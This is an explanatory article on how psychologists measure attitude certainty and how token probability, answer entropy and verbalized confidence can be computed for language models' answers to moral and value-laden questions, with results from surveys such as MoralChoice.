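# Token probability, answer entropy and verbalized confidence as measures of a language model's certainty about its values

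## Attitude certainty in people and its proposed counterparts in language models

An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as a vaccine, a political party or the telling of white lies. Psychologists have defined the term in many ways, but their definitions all include evaluation, according to the handbook chapter *The Psychology of Attitudes and Persuasion*. Attitude certainty is how sure a person is of that evaluation. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that it helps to predict which attitudes people act on. Language models also answer questions about what is right, good or preferable that have no agreed correct answer. Researchers have several ways to measure how firmly a model gives such an answer, but it is much less clear whether any of these measures helps to predict a model's behaviour, as certainty appears to do for people.

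How certain people are of an attitude is distinct from how favourable or extreme the attitude is. Suppose two neighbours rate a planned cycle lane from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good). Ana, who has read the plans and attended both public meetings, gives it +1 and is sure of her rating. Ben gives it +3 because a friend spoke well of it, and he would not be surprised to change his mind. A researcher who recorded only the ratings would mistake Ben for the firmer supporter.

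Psychologists therefore ask about certainty separately, often with a single question (Conner and colleagues, 2022, *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*). This can reveal changes that people's verdicts alone would not show. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave 2,159 people everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Participants judged whether the writer of the post was at fault and reported their confidence, then did both again after most of them had seen a summary of how forum users had judged the case. Among judgments where confidence could still rise, it rose without a change of verdict in 25.9% of cases after people saw how the forum had split, compared with 8.6% in a control group.

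### Certainty and behaviour

Much of the interest in attitude certainty comes from the finding that what people say they favour is often a poor guide to what they do. In *On the predictive validity of attitudes*, Fazio and Zanna (1978) examined confidence as a partial explanation, using puzzles that participants had not seen before. In experiments of this type, people try several kinds of puzzle, rate them, and later play with whichever they like. The experimenter then correlates the ratings with play, on a scale where 0 means that the ratings do not help predict behaviour and 1 means that they predict it perfectly.

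In the first experiment, some participants formed their attitudes by handling the puzzles and others formed them indirectly. The correlation between attitude and behavior was .52 in the first group and .26 in the second, with 15 people in each. Those with direct experience were also more confident, so confidence may or may not have contributed to the difference. In the second experiment, Fazio and Zanna therefore led some people to believe they held their attitudes confidently and others to believe they did not. Those led to believe they were confident acted more consistently with their attitudes, whether their experience was direct or indirect. The correlations were .68 for high confidence and .49 for low among people with direct experience, and .51 and .37 among people with indirect experience. Each group had only 10 to 22 people, so chance could easily produce differences this large. The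 experiment matters mainly for its design, since it tried to change confidence while holding the type of experience fixed.

Psychologists call certainty a moderator here: a variable that changes how strongly one thing predicts another. In a regression the idea looks like this:

behaviour = b₀ + b₁ × attitude + b₂ × certainty + b₃ × (attitude × certainty)

The claim is that b₃ is above zero, meaning that the link between attitude and behaviour grows steeper as certainty rises. Opponents of the cycle lane should be more likely to vote against it when they are certain of their view, and supporters more likely to vote for it. The claim does not imply that greater certainty increases any behaviour overall. Extremity belongs in the same equation where researchers can measure it, because if the more certain participants also hold more extreme attitudes, an analysis without extremity may attribute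 its effect to certainty.

*Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) pooled the results of 88 studies and found an average correlation of .38 between attitudes and behaviour. Certainty was one of five features of attitudes that had relatively large effects on the strength of this correlation. The average effect of the five was .39 on a scale made for comparing correlations, which is about the difference between a correlation of .20 and one of .53. However, many of these studies concerned familiar objects, for which it is hard to tell what causes what. A person may be certain of an attitude because it has stayed the same for years, or because they have already acted on it many times.

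Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, dealt with this by including only studies in which people encountered something new, reported an attitude to it and then had a chance to act. They also required observed behaviour, which excluded studies that measured only intentions. That left 41 studies with 128 experimental conditions and 4,598 participants, and the average correlation between attitudes and behaviour was .52.

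Glasman and Albarracín's results on confidence are weaker than textbook summaries might suggest. Only some of the studies had measured confidence. Among these, the half with higher average confidence had an attitude-behaviour correlation of .59 and the half with lower confidence .52, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparisons between studies are crude because each has its own materials and scales. When Glasman and Albarracín compared conditions within the same research report, those with more confident participants showed stronger attitude-behaviour correlations (the association was .44, and statistically significant). But when they combined the exact effects from studies that allowed their calculation, the result was again not significant. The evidence favours a moderating effect of certainty but does not show that it is large or dependable.

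Glasman and Albarracín's account of the mechanism is more useful for the comparison with language models. They propose that people who doubt an attitude are likely to work it out again when they need to act, and may reach a different one, while confident people reuse the attitude they already have. In their statistical model, confidence was associated with less attitude change between two measurements, and stable attitudes predicted behaviour better. After accounting for stability, they detected no separate link between confidence and the attitude-behaviour correlation. They advise caution about this analysis, which used the less conservative of their two statistical approaches.

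The materials limit what these results can show about values. About half of the conditions concerned things of little consequence, such as puzzles or videos, and nearly half concerned a proposal for comprehensive exams at the participants' own university. Attitudes on matters that touched people's values predicted behaviour somewhat better (.54 against .43), but that advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for the other moderators.

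### The rule of matching specificity

Studies can show that certainty strengthens the link between attitudes and behaviour only if their measures can detect that link. *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (Ajzen and Fishbein, 1977) describes attitudes and behaviours by four elements: target, action, context and time. From a review of existing research, it concludes that strong relations appear only when the attitude and the behaviour correspond closely in at least target and action. For example, "How do you feel about the environment?" is a poor predictor of whether someone takes their glass to the bottle bank this week because, unlike "How do you feel about taking your glass to the bottle bank?", it specifies neither the target (the glass) nor the action (taking it to the bottle bank).

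Later data support the rule. In Glasman and Albarracín's meta-analysis, attitudes towards a specific behaviour correlated .58 with that behaviour, while attitudes towards the object in general correlated .44. The correlation was also higher when people reported the attitude and performed the behaviour in similarly public or private settings (.54) than when one was public and the other private (.37). The two meta-analyses differ less once matching is taken into account, since Kraus's average was close to .52 for studies in which attitude and behaviour matched well.

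Tests of language models can have the same problem. A researcher might ask a model how much it values honesty in general, then check whether it points out an error in a user's spreadsheet. If the answer fails to predict the behaviour, the cause may be the mismatch between the general question and the specific task, so the result is weak evidence about the model's certainty.

### Clarity, correctness and mixed feelings

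*Unpacking Attitude Certainty* (Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker, 2007) separates two kinds of certainty about an attitude. Clarity is the sense that one knows what one's attitude is, and correctness is the sense that it is the right attitude to have. Someone may know that they disapprove of eating meat and still wonder whether they are right to. In the first of four experiments, people's answers to questions about certainty fell into these two groups. The next two experiments found that clarity and correctness had different causes. Expressing an attitude repeatedly raised clarity, and hearing that others agreed raised correctness. In the fourth, greater clarity and greater correctness each made people more resistant to a message that argued against their view.

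*Values and attitude certainty* (Blankenship, Kane and Machacek, 2022) reports three studies in which people who saw an attitude as based in their important values became clearer about what the attitude was, but no more convinced that it was correct. A score for certainty about values that combines clarity and conviction may therefore rise because of one while readers attribute the rise to the other.

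Greater certainty can make some attitudes easier to change. In three experiments, Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008), in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, raised or lowered people's certainty and compared one-sided attitudes with ambivalent ones, in which a person sees both good and bad in the same thing. Greater certainty made one-sided attitudes harder to change but ambivalent attitudes easier to change. They suggest that certainty strengthens the tendencies an attitude already has. One-sided attitudes tend to resist persuasion, while people with mixed feelings are open to arguments from either side, and become more open when they are sure their feelings are mixed. Tormala and Clarkson (2009), in *An Amplification Perspective on Attitude Certainty*, report the same reversal for behaviour, with greater certainty making ambivalent attitudes worse predictors of what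 people did.

This complicates the simple moderator equation, because the sign of b₃ depends on how mixed the attitude is. It also matters for language models, which often answer "it depends". If a model gives that answer every time and reports high confidence in it, the answer is very consistent but can't be used to predict which side the model will take when a task forces a choice.

### How a language model produces an answer

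A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word but sometimes part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses the text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. This process repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature divides the logits before sampling, and lowering it makes the most likely tokens more likely to be picked.

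A model asked "Is it acceptable to lie to spare a friend's feelings? Answer A for yes or B for no." might give the token "A" a probability of 0.70 and "B" a probability of 0.25. The remaining 0.05 would be spread over all other tokens, including those that would begin a sentence such as "It depends on the situation". Over a hundred separate runs, about seventy answers would be A and about twenty-five B. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the probabilities of A and B then depend on the reasoning in that run. The probabilities can also change with the question form, meaning the wording, order of options and answer format. For example, swapping the labels so that A means no and B means yes might change the share of yes answers.

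Training shapes a model's token probabilities. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then apply preference tuning, in which people or another model judge which of several answers is better, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more probable. This tuning includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline some requests and to stay neutral on some contested questions. When a tuned model gives a neutral answer, an observer cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model has no leaning or training has suppressed the expression of one. People also withhold their views, for example about politics at work, but a psychologist can promise them anonymity and ask again.

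### Three candidates for a model's certainty

Token probability is the probability a model assigns to the token or tokens expressing an answer, such as the 0.70 for "A" above. Its closest human counterpart is the accessibility of an attitude, or how readily it comes to mind, which psychologists infer from how quickly a person replies. Answer entropy measures, in bits, the spread of a model's answers to one question over repeated sampling. It is 0 if the answer is always the same and 1 if the answers split evenly between two options. It resembles the stability of an attitude. Verbalized confidence is the certainty a model states when asked, as a number or in words. This method is almost identical to the single question psychologists use to measure certainty in people.

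Theories of how people come to feel certain give some support to the parallel between entropy and stability. Koriat and Adiv (2011) propose that a person builds an attitude on the spot from a sample of the considerations that come to mind, and that certainty reflects how likely a new sample is to lead to the same evaluation. Repeatedly sampling a model's answers is a similar procedure, but one that can be observed directly. People, however, remember their earlier answers, and repeating an attitude makes it clearer to them. A model asked the same question in separate conversations carries nothing from one to the next, so its consistency cannot come from trying to match earlier answers.

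Verbalized confidence uses the same words as a human questionnaire, but "I am 90% sure" is a string of tokens like any other, and preference tuning may have shaped how often a model produces it. A researcher can at least word the question to ask about either clarity or correctness, which isn't possible with token probability or answer entropy. A high token probability or a low entropy shows that one answer dominates, which is at most a counterpart of clarity, and doesn't show whether the model would rate that answer as the right one.

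As with Ana and Ben, how extreme a model's answer is differs from how settled it is. If a model answers on a scale from 1 to 7 and puts 0.9 of its probability on 5, its answer is mild but firm. If it puts 0.5 on 7 and scatters the rest, its most likely answer is more extreme, but it is less settled overall. With only two options, the probabilities no longer separate extremity from firmness. A probability of 0.70 for "A" could come from a strong leaning with some noise or from a slight leaning that is quite consistent.

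For factual questions, researchers can check such measures by comparing a model's confidence with how often it is right. Value-laden questions have no answer key, so the remaining test is the one psychologists have used on people. Researchers record the answer, the certainty and a later choice that matches the question, for many questions, and see whether answers given with more certainty predict the choices better.

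## How token probability, answer entropy and verbalized confidence are computed

To test whether certainty predicts a model's choices, a researcher has to measure certainty as a number. This requires deciding which replies count as the same answer, which question forms to use and how many times to ask each question. Each decision can make the same model look certain or uncertain.

### From replies to choices

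A language model returns text, and many different texts can express one choice. Asked whether it is acceptable to lie to spare a friend's feelings, a model might reply "A", "Yes" or "Yes, that's fine". Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, had to solve this problem in a survey that put 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions, to 28 models. Their solution is the action likelihood, which is the summed probability of all replies that mean the same choice:

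p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every reply s that means action a

Here x is the question. If the token "A", which means yes, has a probability of 0.70 and other replies that mean yes have a combined probability of 0.02, the action likelihood of yes is 0.72.

Even a one-letter answer requires adding up the probabilities of several tokens, because a model's vocabulary usually contains more than one token for the same letter, such as a capital, a lower-case letter and versions with a space in front. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments by answering A or B. They found seven tokens that read as "A" in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1 and summed their probabilities.

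Some probability always remains on replies that pick neither option. The larger of the two Llama 3.1 models in that study gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than the labels, while most of the other models gave almost none. A researcher can keep this remainder as a third outcome or rescale the two options' probabilities to sum to 1. Rescaling turns 0.70 and 0.25 into 0.74 and 0.26, but it discards replies such as "it depends". How the researcher treats refusals can also change the measured certainty substantially.

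Action entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the actions:

H(x) = −Σ p(a | x) × log₂ p(a | x), summed over the actions a

Entropy is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. For a choice between two actions, it is 1 bit when one action has a probability of 0.5, 0.88 bits at 0.7, 0.47 at 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.99. The maximum entropy rises with the number of options and reaches 2.8 bits on a scale from 1 to 7, so entropies from questions with different numbers of options are not directly comparable.

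### Entropy within and between question forms

These two formulas apply to a single question form. Scherrer and colleagues wanted the choice a model makes whatever the wording, so they wrote each scenario in six forms. They used three templates (choosing a letter, repeating the preferred action and comparing the two actions), each with both orders of the options. The marginal action likelihood averages over the forms:

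p(a | Z) = Σ p(a | z) × p(z), summed over the forms z in the set Z

The weight p(z) sets how much each form counts in the average. Scherrer and colleagues weight all forms equally, but they point out that nobody knows how often real users would choose each form, and that other weights can lead to different conclusions. Applying the entropy formula to the averaged probabilities gives the marginal action entropy, or total entropy for short.

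A high total entropy can arise in two ways, and two further quantities tell them apart. One is the average of the entropies within each form. The other is the disagreement between forms, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With n equally weighted forms:

average entropy within forms = (1/n) × Σ H(z)

disagreement between forms = (1/n) × Σ KL(z), where KL(z) = Σ p(a | z) × log₂ [p(a | z) / p(a | Z)]

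Scherrer and colleagues subtract the disagreement from 1 and call the result question-form consistency.

Total entropy is exactly the sum of these two quantities. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so the disagreement breaks into two averages. The average containing log₂ p(a | z) equals minus the entropy within forms. The average containing −log₂ p(a | Z) equals the total entropy, because averaging p(a | z) over the forms gives p(a | Z). Therefore:

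total entropy = average entropy within forms + disagreement between forms

The table applies this to three invented models that each answer one question in six forms.

| Model | Probability of action 1 in forms 1–3 | Probability of action 1 in forms 4–6 | Total entropy (bits) | Average within forms | Disagreement between forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form-driven | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Evenly split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
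| Mixed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

All three have a total entropy of 1 bit, but for different reasons. The form-driven model always picks action 1 in three forms and action 2 in the other three. If forms 1–3 list action 1 first, it is picking whichever action comes first. The evenly split model is unaffected by the form and is equally likely to pick either action each time. Researchers who used only one question form would measure zero entropy for the form-driven model and mistake it for a model with a settled view. Scherrer and colleagues warn that the form-driven pattern is hard to interpret, since such a model appears to hold a definite belief in each form, but the belief changes with the wording. Its total entropy also depends on which forms the researchers choose. If four forms led it to pick one action and two led it to pick the other, it would be 0.92 bits instead of 1.

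### Sampling error

For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a researcher can read the probability of a one-token answer directly. Longer replies have far too many possible wordings to list, and some providers do not disclose token probabilities at all. Scherrer and colleagues therefore estimate the action likelihood by sampling. They collect M replies to each form at a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, and sort the replies into actions with fixed rules:

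estimated p(a | z) = number of replies that mean a / M

Small samples make models look more certain than they are. Suppose a model picks one of two actions with probability 0.9, so its true entropy is 0.47 bits. Ten samples will all agree about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and when they do, the estimated entropy is zero. On average, the ten-sample estimate is 0.38 bits. Twenty samples all agree about 12% of the time, and fifty about 0.5%. Ten identical answers are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true probability as low as 0.74.

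Small samples also distort the split between the two sources of entropy. With five samples in each of six forms, the evenly split model would average about 0.83 bits of entropy within forms instead of 1, and about 0.14 bits of spurious disagreement between forms. With a single sample per form, the entropy within forms is always zero, so a researcher would attribute all of the spread to the wording.

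### Open-ended answers

Many value-laden questions have no fixed options. If a researcher asks "What do you think about white lies?" ten times, the model may produce ten different texts. The entropy over those texts would be 3.3 bits, the maximum, even if all ten made the same point. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping replies that mean the same thing and computing the entropy over the groups. If six replies approve of white lies, three condemn them and one refuses to generalise, the semantic entropy is 1.3 bits. Scherrer and colleagues note that their action entropy is the same quantity, which they trace to work by Melamed and by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar. It differs only in that a survey fixes the groups in advance.

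Grouping answers by meaning is harder for values than for facts. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" clearly agree, but it is less clear whether "white lies are wrong but forgivable" should be grouped with answers that approve of white lies or answers that condemn them. Finer groups give a higher entropy, so two researchers who group the same replies differently can get different results.

Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models*, avoid groups altogether with a score they call semantic graph entropy. They took 10,000 moral questions, had a language model write ten paraphrases of each, and collected answers from five models. Software converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they measured the distance between every pair of answers to the same question. The score is:

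consistency = 1 − D × H, where H = −Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ

D is the average distance between two answers, and pᵢ is answer i's share of all the distances, so an answer far from the others has a large share. On 1,000 questions, the score correlated .56 with people's judgments of consistency, compared with .52 for the best existing measure. When Bonagiri and colleagues replaced each answer with a short moral rule that a model had extracted from it, the correlation rose to .70, compared with .63 for the best existing measure.

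Despite its name, the score does not behave like an entropy over opinions. H is the same when ten answers split five against five as when all ten are equally far apart, so D is needed to distinguish the two cases. The score is also not in bits and cannot be compared with action entropy. Because the answers come from different paraphrases, it combines the effect of wording with the randomness that would remain under a single wording.

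### Correcting for the order of the options

Models often favour the option in a particular position, and this can be mistaken for certainty. Buchanan and Foster's study shows how large the problem is. In each question, a model chose between two portfolios described only by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and answered with one token before any reasoning. The questions are value-laden because how much risk to accept for a higher return is a matter of preference, but they have little to do with ethics.

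In 170 of the questions both options were the same portfolio. A model that treats identical options alike should give each label half the probability. Buchanan and Foster scored this as:

score = 1 − |p(A) − p(B)| / (p(A) + p(B))

A score of 1 means an even split, and 0 means that all the probability is on one label. Nine of the twelve models averaged below 0.1, so they placed on average more than 95% of the probability on one of two identical options. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.000. If token probability measured certainty, these models would be almost sure which of two identical portfolios they preferred. The scores also changed with wording. Mistral's Ministral 3 8B went from 0.09 to 0.72 when the same information appeared as a compact list.

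The correction is to ask each question in both orders and average the log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's, which at a temperature of 1 is the gap between their logits. Zero means an even split. The formula is:

corrected log-odds = ½ × (gap in the original order − gap in the swapped order)

Each gap is the log probability of A minus that of B. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.88 when the riskier portfolio is labelled A, and 0.73 when the safer one is. The gaps are 2 and 1. Half their difference is 0.5, a slight leaning towards the riskier portfolio, or a probability of 0.62. Half their sum is 1.5, the advantage of being option A. The subtraction removes this advantage if it is the same size in both orders.

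Averaging the probabilities, as Scherrer and colleagues do, gives the riskier portfolio 0.57 instead of 0.62. This means that if half of users listed that portfolio first, 57% of all users would see the model choose it. The corrected log-odds estimate the model's leaning without the position effect, which is closer to what a measure of attitude should capture.

Position mattered most when the options were close in value. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open-weight models chose the same position in both orders, which means that position rather than content decided the choice. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that required a trade-off, and in 42% of pairs that were equally good according to the preferences estimated for the model. The average size of the corrected log-odds fell across these three groups, from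 6.1 to 4.2 to 1.8. Using a single order is therefore especially risky in studies of certainty, which are most concerned with such close questions.

### Models that reason before answering

Because a reasoning model's final answer depends on the reasoning in that run, *Variational Reasoning for Language Models (2025)* expresses the answer's overall probability as a sum over all the reasoning traces, or texts, that the model could produce:

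p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r), summed over the traces r

This differs from the probability the model would give if it answered without reasoning. It also differs from the probability at the end of any one trace, because a single completion does not show how much support an answer gets from all the other completions (*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, 2026).

Suppose 70% of a model's traces lead to approving of a white lie and 30% to disapproving, and each trace ends with a probability of 0.99 for the answer it supports. The entropy at the end of any one trace is 0.08 bits. Over all traces, the probability of approval is about 0.70 and the entropy is 0.89 bits. This total can be split into uncertainty within traces and between them, as it was for question forms, and almost all of it is between traces. Sampling final answers in separate conversations captures that uncertainty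 because each conversation has a new trace, while reading the token probability after a single trace misses it.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) tracks a model's answer during reasoning by stopping a trace at several points, generating many new continuations from each point and recording their final answers. The paper applies this method to sixteen open-weight models on mathematics and science questions. It also proves that two traces can have the same entropy at every point even when their most probable answers differ. On a value-laden yes-or-no question, a model might give yes a probability of 0.8 before reasoning and no a probability of 0.8 afterwards. The entropy is 0.72 bits both times and does not show that the answer has reversed, so a researcher also needs to record the probability of each answer.

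The options still need to be swapped when a model reasons before answering. Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain themselves before choosing, and estimated how much being listed first raised an option's log-odds of being chosen, on average. This advantage grew from 0.17 to 2.63 in the smaller Llama 3.1 model, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Google's Gemma 2. In Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, it went from 0.30 to −1.14, which favours the second position.

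### Asking a model for its confidence

Verbalized confidence needs no access to token probabilities, only a prompt. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, use a typical two-step procedure. The model first answers a question. A new prompt then shows it the question and the answer it gave, and asks how likely the answer is to be correct, in most versions without any reasoning. They used three scales:

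- ten phrases, each with a range of probabilities, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0)
- a whole number from 0 to 100
- a single digit from 0 to 9

On the worded scale, each phrase counted as the middle of its range, so "Likely" (0.6–0.7) became 0.65. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) instead prompts the model to reflect briefly on why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong, then give the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is wrong. A researcher has to subtract that number from 1 before comparing it with the others.

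The confidence scale made little difference for Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Stated confidence differed from the share of correct answers by 0.12 on average with phrases, 0.16 with numbers up to 100 and 0.17 with single digits. The chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one (the AUROC) was 0.71, 0.73 and 0.68, respectively.

Kumaran and colleagues also studied what determines the confidence Gemma reports. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in that confidence. The model's internal state at the line break just after the answer explained a further 38%. When they copied that state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the reported confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Gemma's verbalized confidence therefore reflects more than token probability. All of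 their questions had correct answers, so the study doesn't show whether a similar signal exists for value judgments.

These prompts need rewording for value-laden questions, because "How likely is your answer to be correct?" assumes there is a correct answer. A researcher can ask about clarity ("How sure are you that this is your view?") or correctness ("How sure are you that this is the right view?"). They could also ask "How likely are you to give the same answer if asked again?" and check the model's reply by repeatedly sampling its answer to the original question.

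### What a choice probability can and cannot reveal

Answer entropy does not distinguish a model with a settled view that two options are equal from a model with no settled view. Either model may choose each option half the time, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Similarly, a person might toss a coin to choose between two charities because they have studied both and found them equally good, or because they know nothing about either.

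Improving one option slightly could help to distinguish a tie from indecision. If the options were exactly tied, a small improvement should produce a clear preference, whereas an undecided model may stay near an even split. Buchanan and Foster estimated how steeply each model's log-odds of choosing an option rise with its value, on a scale where one unit is worth roughly one percentage point of return. Starting from an even split, a one-unit improvement would raise the probability of choosing the better portfolio to about 0.81 in Gemma 4 31B but only to 0.51 in the smaller Llama 3.1 model. A shallow slope only suggests indecision, though, since it may reflect how random a model's choices are in general.

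A model that views two options as equal may not split its probability evenly between them, as the identical portfolios showed. Toney and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, found a related mismatch with chance events. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts, such as a request to roll a six-sided die. The models always returned a possible result, but their token probabilities did not match the true odds, such as one in six for each number on a fair die. Token probabilities describe how likely a model is to produce a given text, and they need not match the probability of the event that the text describes.

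Buchanan and Foster note that it takes many pairs of options to separate the strength of a preference from the consistency of the choices. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same attitude to risk but with target slopes of 1, 2 and 4, where a steeper slope means more decisive choices, and measured slopes of 1.00, 2.00 and 3.99. Training can therefore make a model's choices more decisive even when it isn't intended to change what the model favours, so raw probabilities are a poor basis for comparing the certainty of different models.

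The strength of a preference also shifts within one model. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on return and risk, the odds between the original two changed in every model. They conclude that the models' rankings were fairly stable but the strength of their preferences was not. A certainty measure based on probabilities depends on that strength.

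In the moderator equation, certainty changes how strongly an attitude predicts behaviour. But if a researcher uses the probability of one of two actions as the attitude and the entropy as the certainty, the attitude fully determines the certainty. For example, a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 always gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. A positive interaction would then show only that extreme probabilities predict behaviour especially well. To avoid this, the researcher needs a separate measure of certainty, such as verbalized confidence or the disagreement between question forms. Alternatively, the model can rate an action from 1 to 7, with the average rating as the attitude and the spread as the certainty, though ratings near either end of the scale leave little room for spread.

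### Choosing a measure without an answer key

On factual questions, researchers can usually tell which measure works best by checking calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Value-laden questions have no answer key, so Bonagiri and colleagues built a score that measures consistency instead of accuracy.

Using majority opinion as the answer key would measure only how well a model's confidence tracks agreement with the people surveyed. This method would count a model's confidence in an unpopular view as an error.

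Measures of certainty have to be tested against stability and behaviour instead. A test of stability asks whether answers given with more certainty are more likely to survive a new wording or a counterargument. The AUROC still works here, with unchanged answers counted as the positive cases. The test must use question forms that were not used to measure certainty, because answer entropy is a measure of stability and will predict further samples from the same forms. A test against later behaviour is harder to pass by accident, because a habit such as picking option A has no obvious counterpart when the model is writing an email or correcting a spreadsheet.

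## Surveys of models' answers to moral dilemmas

Several large surveys have recorded language models' answers to moral dilemmas and how firmly the models gave them. All the questions involve values, though almost everyone agrees on the answers to some of them. Scherrer and colleagues conducted the earliest of these surveys, MoralChoice, on 28 models in May and June 2023.

### Clear and ambiguous scenarios

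MoralChoice has 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones. GPT-4 wrote the clear scenarios from ten moral rules, such as "do not kill" and "do not cheat", and each was kept only if at least two of three annotators agreed that one action was clearly better. In one, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. For the ambiguous scenarios, the researchers wrote 100 by hand and gave them to an older OpenAI model as examples to generate more. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life. The researchers themselves judged which scenarios were ambiguous, and the annotators confirmed only the clear ones.

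Each model answered each of the six question forms five times per clear scenario (30 replies) and ten times per ambiguous scenario (60 replies).

On the clear scenarios, most models gave the better action a high probability. Many of the exceptions were about sport and games. Shi and Scherrer (2024) report in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* that 11 of the 28 models preferred to fake a foul in a basketball game. They speculate that the pre-training text contains many examples of people doing so.

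On the ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain and chose each action about half the time. Seven models had a clear preference in most cases: three from OpenAI (including GPT-4), two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Google's text-bison-001 and flan-t5-xl. All but flan-t5-xl were commercial. The total entropy of the seven averaged 0.7 bits, which corresponds to a split of about 80 to 20. This average doesn't show how their certainty varied between scenarios, because a model that was fully certain on three scenarios in ten and evenly split on the rest would also average 0.7.

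Four of the seven models, GPT-4, Claude 1.3, Claude Instant 1.1 and text-bison-001, also tended to favour the same choices. Across the ambiguous scenarios, their choice probabilities correlated at 0.75 or more for every pair. None of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second group, which contained open models and two commercial ones from AI21 Labs. For example, all four declined to help the terminally ill mother die and favoured continuing a revolution against an oppressive regime even though lives would be lost. However, GPT-4 disagreed with the other three on whether to force a sick sister to take her medicine.

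The four models must have been responding to the content of the scenarios. Chance is a poor explanation for correlations this high, and a shared habit of picking the first option would largely cancel out because each scenario appeared in both orders. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave the models their shared leanings. If so, the agreement shows mainly that the companies trained their models in similar ways, and it adds little evidence about how firmly any one model holds a view.

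### Certainty within a wording and across wordings

To find out where the uncertainty came from, Scherrer and colleagues plotted each model as a point. Its horizontal position is the average entropy within question forms, and its vertical position is the disagreement between forms. A model that chose at random would sit at the bottom right. Lines at 0.7 bits of entropy and 0.4 bits of disagreement divide the plot into four regions, which Shi and Scherrer interpret as follows:

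| | Disagreement between forms below 0.4 | Disagreement between forms above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy within forms below 0.7 | The model understands the question consistently and has a fixed opinion | Hard to interpret; the model may be responding to something other than the meaning, such as the order of the options |
| Entropy within forms above 0.7 | The model expresses no strong opinion | Hard to interpret; the model may not understand the question or may have no opinion |

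No model had both high entropy and high disagreement. That combination was impossible because the two would add up to more than 1.1 bits, and total entropy for two actions can't exceed 1 bit.

The plot is most useful for six small models that had high total entropy even on the clear scenarios. Three of them, OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, were certain of their answer to each wording, but the answer changed with the wording. The researchers read the replies and found that the answers depended on the order of the actions and on which of the three templates was used. The other three, Google's flan-t5-small and two small BLOOMZ models from the BigScience project, responded similarly to every wording but did not commit to either action. The OpenAI models are real examples of the form-driven pattern, which a survey with only one question form would have missed.

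In this survey, the models' sensitivity to wording barely changed between the clear and the ambiguous scenarios, so it depended mainly on the model. Uncertainty within a single wording depended on both the model and the scenario.

### Confidence on the Moral Machine dilemmas

In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) found less evidence that certainty depends on the question. They tested 32 open-weight models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, a car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups will die. There were 1,000 scenarios for each of nine dimensions, including the number of people, their age, their social status and whether the car has to swerve. They began each reply with the word "Case", read the logits for "1" and "2", and computed the entropy of the choice between them.

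Confidence varied more between models than between dimensions. Most of Google's Gemma models were confident across dimensions, while Meta's Llama models tended to be much less confident. People strongly favour saving more lives but are close to evenly divided on whether the car should swerve or stay on course, whereas most models were about equally confident on both.

This is consistent with MoralChoice, whose clear scenarios each include an obviously bad action. Models may distinguish an easy case from a dilemma without distinguishing one dilemma from another. The order of the cases could also explain part of the pattern, because the confidence score does not average over both orders. A habit of answering "1" would raise a model's confidence equally in all nine dimensions. Buchanan and Foster found a similar habit in a later Gemma model using identical portfolios.

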